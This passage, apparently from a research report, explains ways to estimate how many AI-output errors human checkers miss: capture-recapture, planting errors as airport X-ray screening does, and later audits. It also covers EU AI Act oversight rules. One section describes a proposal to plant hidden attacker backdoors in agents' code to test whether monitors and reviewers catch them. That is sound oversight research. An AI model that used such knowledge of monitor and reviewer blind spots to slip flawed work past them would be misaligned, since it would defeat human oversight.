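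*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* has the same limitation. In that pilot, 31 physicians used an AI tool to help write 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of the AI-generated notes for errors. Such ratings can reveal common types of error, but they give only a lower limit on the number of errors.

### Estimating misses with two reviewers

When two people check the same outputs independently, researchers can estimate how many errors both of them missed. The method is called capture-recapture, because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations from how many marked animals they catch again. Suppose reviewer A finds 24 errors and reviewer B finds 20, with 12 on both lists, and researchers have confirmed that all the errors are real.

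B found 12 of A's 24 errors, or half. If B also found half of all the errors, B's 20 errors imply a total of about 40. The general formula is

total = (A's errors × B's errors) / errors in common = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

| | B found | B missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| A missed | 8 | about 8 | about 16 |
| Total | 20 | about 20 | about 40 |

Together, they found 32 different errors (24 + 20 − 12), so both missed about eight. A's catch rate is about 60% and B's about 50%. If A is the physician who normally approves the documents, the 60% estimates how well the documents are checked in practice. Because the numbers are small, the estimate of the total is uncertain, and the true total could be anywhere from the 32 known errors to about 48.

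The calculation assumes that A is no more likely to find an error because B found it. That is rarely true, since errors that are obvious to one person are usually obvious to another. Suppose there are 100 errors and both reviewers miss 20% of the obvious ones and 70% of the subtle ones:

| Errors | True number | Found by each reviewer | Found by both, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 40 | 32 |
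| Subtle | 50 | 15 | 4.5 |
| All | 100 | 55 | 36.5 |

The formula gives 55 × 55 / 36.5, or about 83 errors instead of 100. That estimate implies that neither reviewer found about nine of the errors, when the actual number is about 26. The obvious errors create a large overlap between the lists, which makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are.

Separate calculations for obvious and subtle errors would give the correct 50 of each. But no calculation can count errors that neither reviewer is able to find. Gan and Gan give the example of a human reviewer and a second model that rely on the same incorrect reference material. Errors hidden by that material would appear on neither reviewer's list, so they would not change the estimate. When both reviewers would miss the same errors for a reason like this, researchers should treat the estimated total as a minimum. The estimate can instead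 be too high if the reviewers look for different things, such as doses and dates, and so find few of the same errors.

### Planting errors in live work

Airports have long tested their security staff during ordinary shifts. A system called threat image projection inserts pictures of threats, such as guns or bombs, into some X-ray images of passengers' bags. The screeners don't know which images contain one, and the system records how many they detect. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the inserted threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%.

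This is far above the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. But finding threats is the screeners' main task, they know the system plants some, and they get regular feedback.

Some of the planted threats are also easy to recognise as tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images and found that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags and suitcases. A catch rate based on such images may overstate how well screeners detect real threats. Planted errors in text could have the same problem if they differ in style from the model's own mistakes, so researchers would do better to reuse errors the model made earlier.

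Planting errors also changes how well people check. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Students found more Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback on their accuracy, and false alarms remained rare. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the more often a letter appeared in the added displays, the more their detection of it improved. Planted errors can therefore make work safer, but mainly by helping people find errors of the same type. The catch rate measured with planted errors will then be too high for other types.

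Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for AI companies. A company would plant flaws in its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for an attacker, and count how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. Companies have already allowed such tests of their monitors, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. They mention a precedent in medicine, where laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

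This test would count skipped checks as well as failed ones. If the company also recorded which flaws reached a person, it could separate the two. But people see so little of the agents' activity that few randomly placed flaws would reach them. To measure how well people check, the company would also have to plant flaws among the items it sends them. Pistillo and colleagues expect even these tests to overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

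### Auditing accepted outputs later

Alternatively, researchers can let people work as usual and have experts examine a random sample of the outputs afterwards. This covers the errors the model actually makes, and it need not affect how people check. To calculate a miss rate, researchers have to sample outputs that people rejected or corrected as well as those they accepted.

Suppose people accept 9,500 of 10,000 outputs and reject 500. Experts examine 400 of the accepted outputs and find 12 wrong, or 3%, which implies about 285 wrong outputs among all those accepted. They also examine 100 of the rejected outputs and find 60 wrong, which implies that people caught about 300 wrong outputs. The miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, is then 285 / (285 + 300), or about 49%. Sampling error in the accepted outputs alone means the miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from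 about 35% to 62%.

The experts need more time or better sources than the original checkers, or they will miss many of the same errors. Even the annotators of the dictated notes, who had a careful transcript, missed some errors. An audit also comes too late to prevent harm from the errors it finds.

### Ethics and cost

An organisation should plant errors only if missing them cannot hurt anyone. Anthropic's experiment met this condition because only the text of the prompt changed. A hospital that planted a wrong dose in a drafted reply would need software to stop the message if the physician approved it. It would also have to get the correct reply to the patient without significant delay.

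Staff should know that their employer plants errors and what happens to people who miss them, but not where or when the errors will appear. Under EU rules, airport screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they screen again. The rule protects passengers, but it also gives screeners a reason to look for signs that an image was planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that looking for such signs could distract screeners from real threats.

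Audits avoid deceiving staff but take more expert time than planting errors. If 3% of accepted outputs are wrong, experts must examine about 33 to find one miss, or about 3,300 to find 100. At ten minutes each, that takes about 550 hours. Planting 100 errors yields 100 observations immediately, although somebody has to write the errors and make sure they are harmless. Having two people check every output also takes a lot of time, and Becker and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether it reduces misses of rare targets. Having two reviewers check a small random sample takes less time and is enough for capture-recapture.

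### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of some AI systems, but it doesn't set a maximum miss rate. Under Article 14, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the output or stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

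Awareness is a weak safeguard, since training and instructions did not prevent automation bias in earlier experiments. Gan and Gan point out that another provision, Article 26, requires organisations to assign oversight to competent people but does not specify how to keep them competent when AI does the routine work. These rules also do not cover many of the uses in which people now check language models. For example, according to Stoiacovici and colleagues, the Act does not govern clinicians' informal use of consumer chatbots.

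Article 14 does not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

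The strictest requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If both recorded their verdicts before comparing them, and someone later established which identifications were wrong, their records would also provide the counts needed for capture-recapture.
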